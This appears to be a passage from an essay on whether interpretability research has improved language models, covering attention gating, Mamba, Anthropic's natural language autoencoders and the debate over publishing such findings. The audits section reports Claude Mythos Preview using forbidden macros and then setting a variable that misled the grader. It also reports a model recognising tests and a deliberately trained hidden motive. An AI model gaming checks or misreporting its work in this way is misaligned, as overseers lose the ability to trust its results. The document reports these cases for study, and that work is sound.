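| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the values, before attention combines them | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that never closes below one half | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last variant left the sink almost untouched and still achieved nearly half of the perplexity improvement, while the shared gate left a large sink and achieved about 85% of it. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets each head compute more complicated functions. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that several ways of giving heads a separate sink left overall performance about the same. Removing the sink may matter more for long inputs, but Qiu and colleagues say they cannot rigorously explain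 that result.

However, understanding models' internals could have led to the gate. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that Bondarenko and colleagues had already used gating in 2023 to reduce extreme concentrations of attention. The 2023 paper's subtitle describes the aim as "helping attention heads do nothing". Bondarenko and colleagues studied older kinds of model and wanted to make them easier to store at low numerical precision.

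Mamba is mixed evidence that interpretability findings have changed how models are built. Gu and Dao say that they built on intuition from the induction and copying tasks, which is stronger evidence of influence than a citation. But the original copying task was older than the work on induction heads, and earlier researchers had tried special cases of selection. According to Gu and Dao, the main obstacle had been speed, because a model whose matrices change at every token can't use the fast algorithm that earlier models relied on. They had to write a new algorithm suited to graphics processors. Induction heads gave them a good test of what a language model needs and probably helped them avoid some failed designs, but much of the work was engineering.

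Whether any of this counts as a success for interpretability depends partly on how interpretability is defined. Potts defines it broadly and includes the research on attention sinks. A stricter definition might include only the work on induction heads, in which researchers identified a circuit. The streaming work fits Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding well, because its researchers explained a failure, predicted that one dedicated token would prevent it, and tested the prediction. The gate fits that definition less well, because the explanation came after the design.

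These findings changed parts that every later model could share, so one discovery could benefit many models. None of the findings concerned a fault in code. An explanation of why one model writes an insecure query may be useless for the next model.

### Tracing a fault to its training data

The clearest report of debugging inside a laboratory comes from Anthropic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation-to-text method that Yogesh criticised. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The trained autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

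Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In all five conversations the researchers examined, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to well before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

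This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. Such data would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints. They later found examples of this.

An interpretability method helped trace a fault in a production model to its likely source. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that the researchers discovered the data "that caused this". The paper makes the slightly weaker claim that the data matched and supported their hypothesis. Neither document says whether the team removed the examples and retrained the model, or gives the rate of foreign-language replies before and after. They also don't compare the method with a simpler search. Language-detection software could have listed every training example whose prompt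 and response were in different languages, although someone would first have had to think of looking for them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs helped trace another unusual behaviour to the model's training data. They also used NLAs to study "answer thrashing", in which the model's calculations kept giving 24 but it kept writing 48. They already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers.

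Another case is closer to a coding agent's work. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a code-execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on that stored result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this account. An agent that ignores a surprising tool result could also ignore a failing test, so a fix would be valuable, but the paper doesn't report one.

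### Audits and improvements

Most of the other uses in Anthropic's documents are safety audits, which examine what a model does without necessarily changing it. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a task that prohibited them, then set a variable called `No_macro_used=True`. The descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead the grader. They also suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with under 1% of the ordinary conversations examined. This finding might affect how much developers trust a coding score, but it doesn't raise the score.

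In a controlled experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which among other things made it break coding conventions. Automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motive 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them. When the auditors could search only the pretraining documents, which contained the source of the motive, plain search worked well and NLAs added nothing. A company that trains a coding model can search its own data, but there is usually far too much to read without a good guess about what to look for.

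The descriptions also often invent details about the text, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, tested whether accurate reconstruction requires sensible descriptions. The test began with an NLA for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had been taught to write implausible statements. After training, this NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as the others, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't prove that a description is true. The language-switching diagnosis is more convincing because the researchers found the bad data.

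The method is also limited by the computation it requires. Training an NLA on a Google model with 27 billion weights took 16 GPUs a day and a half, and once trained, the NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to apply the method to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and a coding agent's session can easily exceed that.

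Other labs have published less about this kind of debugging. OpenAI found the toxic-persona feature in models it had deliberately trained on bad data, and Goodfire has tested probe-based rewards on an open Google model. Neither result shows that a company fixed a coding product this way.

### Whether to publish such findings

In 2023, some AI safety researchers raised the concern that if understanding models makes them better, it may also speed up the development of systems that nobody knows how to control. By then, work on induction heads had already influenced the design of H3. One proposal was to show sensitive findings to a small trusted group first and publish only those with little potential to increase capabilities.

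Commenters on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagree about how dangerous publishing is. One argues that publishing helps safety more than it helps capabilities, because so few people work on interpretability compared with the number improving models directly. The same commenter doubts that research with another aim will produce gains that many engineers have tried and failed to find.

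Another commenter thinks interpretability has seemed harmless only because it doesn't work well yet. On this view, the knowledge needed to control a network is largely the same knowledge needed to improve it, and nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will help more with control than with improvement. A third commenter worries that each gain in understanding helps someone build a larger and more complicated network, so the advantage soon disappears.

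Secrecy also harms the research. One reply quotes the writer 1a3orn, who compares interpretability tools to cars and programming libraries, which became good because thousands of people used and improved them. He would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then examine their own models fairly easily.

The history of H3 and Mamba supports the cautious side, but only modestly, because the interpretability finding was one of several influences on these architectures. Research on attention sinks may have had more effect on released models, but much of it aimed at efficiency from the start, so a rule for safety researchers would hardly have delayed it. A company that gained an advantage from interpretability would have both commercial and safety reasons to keep quiet, so the absence of published cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

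### A record that would count as proof

A convincing record would begin with a fault in a production coding model, such as ignoring a failing test, and a measurement of how often it occurs. The laboratory would describe what it found inside the model and what it changed as a result, whether the data, the reward or the weights. It would then report the fault's rate on new tasks after the change, along with pass@1 and the rates of other faults, to show that the change did not make the model worse in other ways.

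The record would also need a comparison. A second team could try to fix the same fault without access to activations, using searches of the training data, extra examples and ordinary tests, with the same time and computation. If that team took much longer or failed, the finding would deserve credit. For a change in architecture, the laboratory would train several otherwise identical models with the change and several without it, and show that the explanation had narrowed the search before the results were known.

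No laboratory appears to have published such a record. Qiu and colleagues measured a gain from their design, and released models adopted it, but they found the design by comparing variants. Anthropic's diagnosis of language switching in Opus 4.6 did come from the model's internals. If Anthropic then corrected the data, it could supply much of what is missing by reporting how often the model switched languages before and after the correction.
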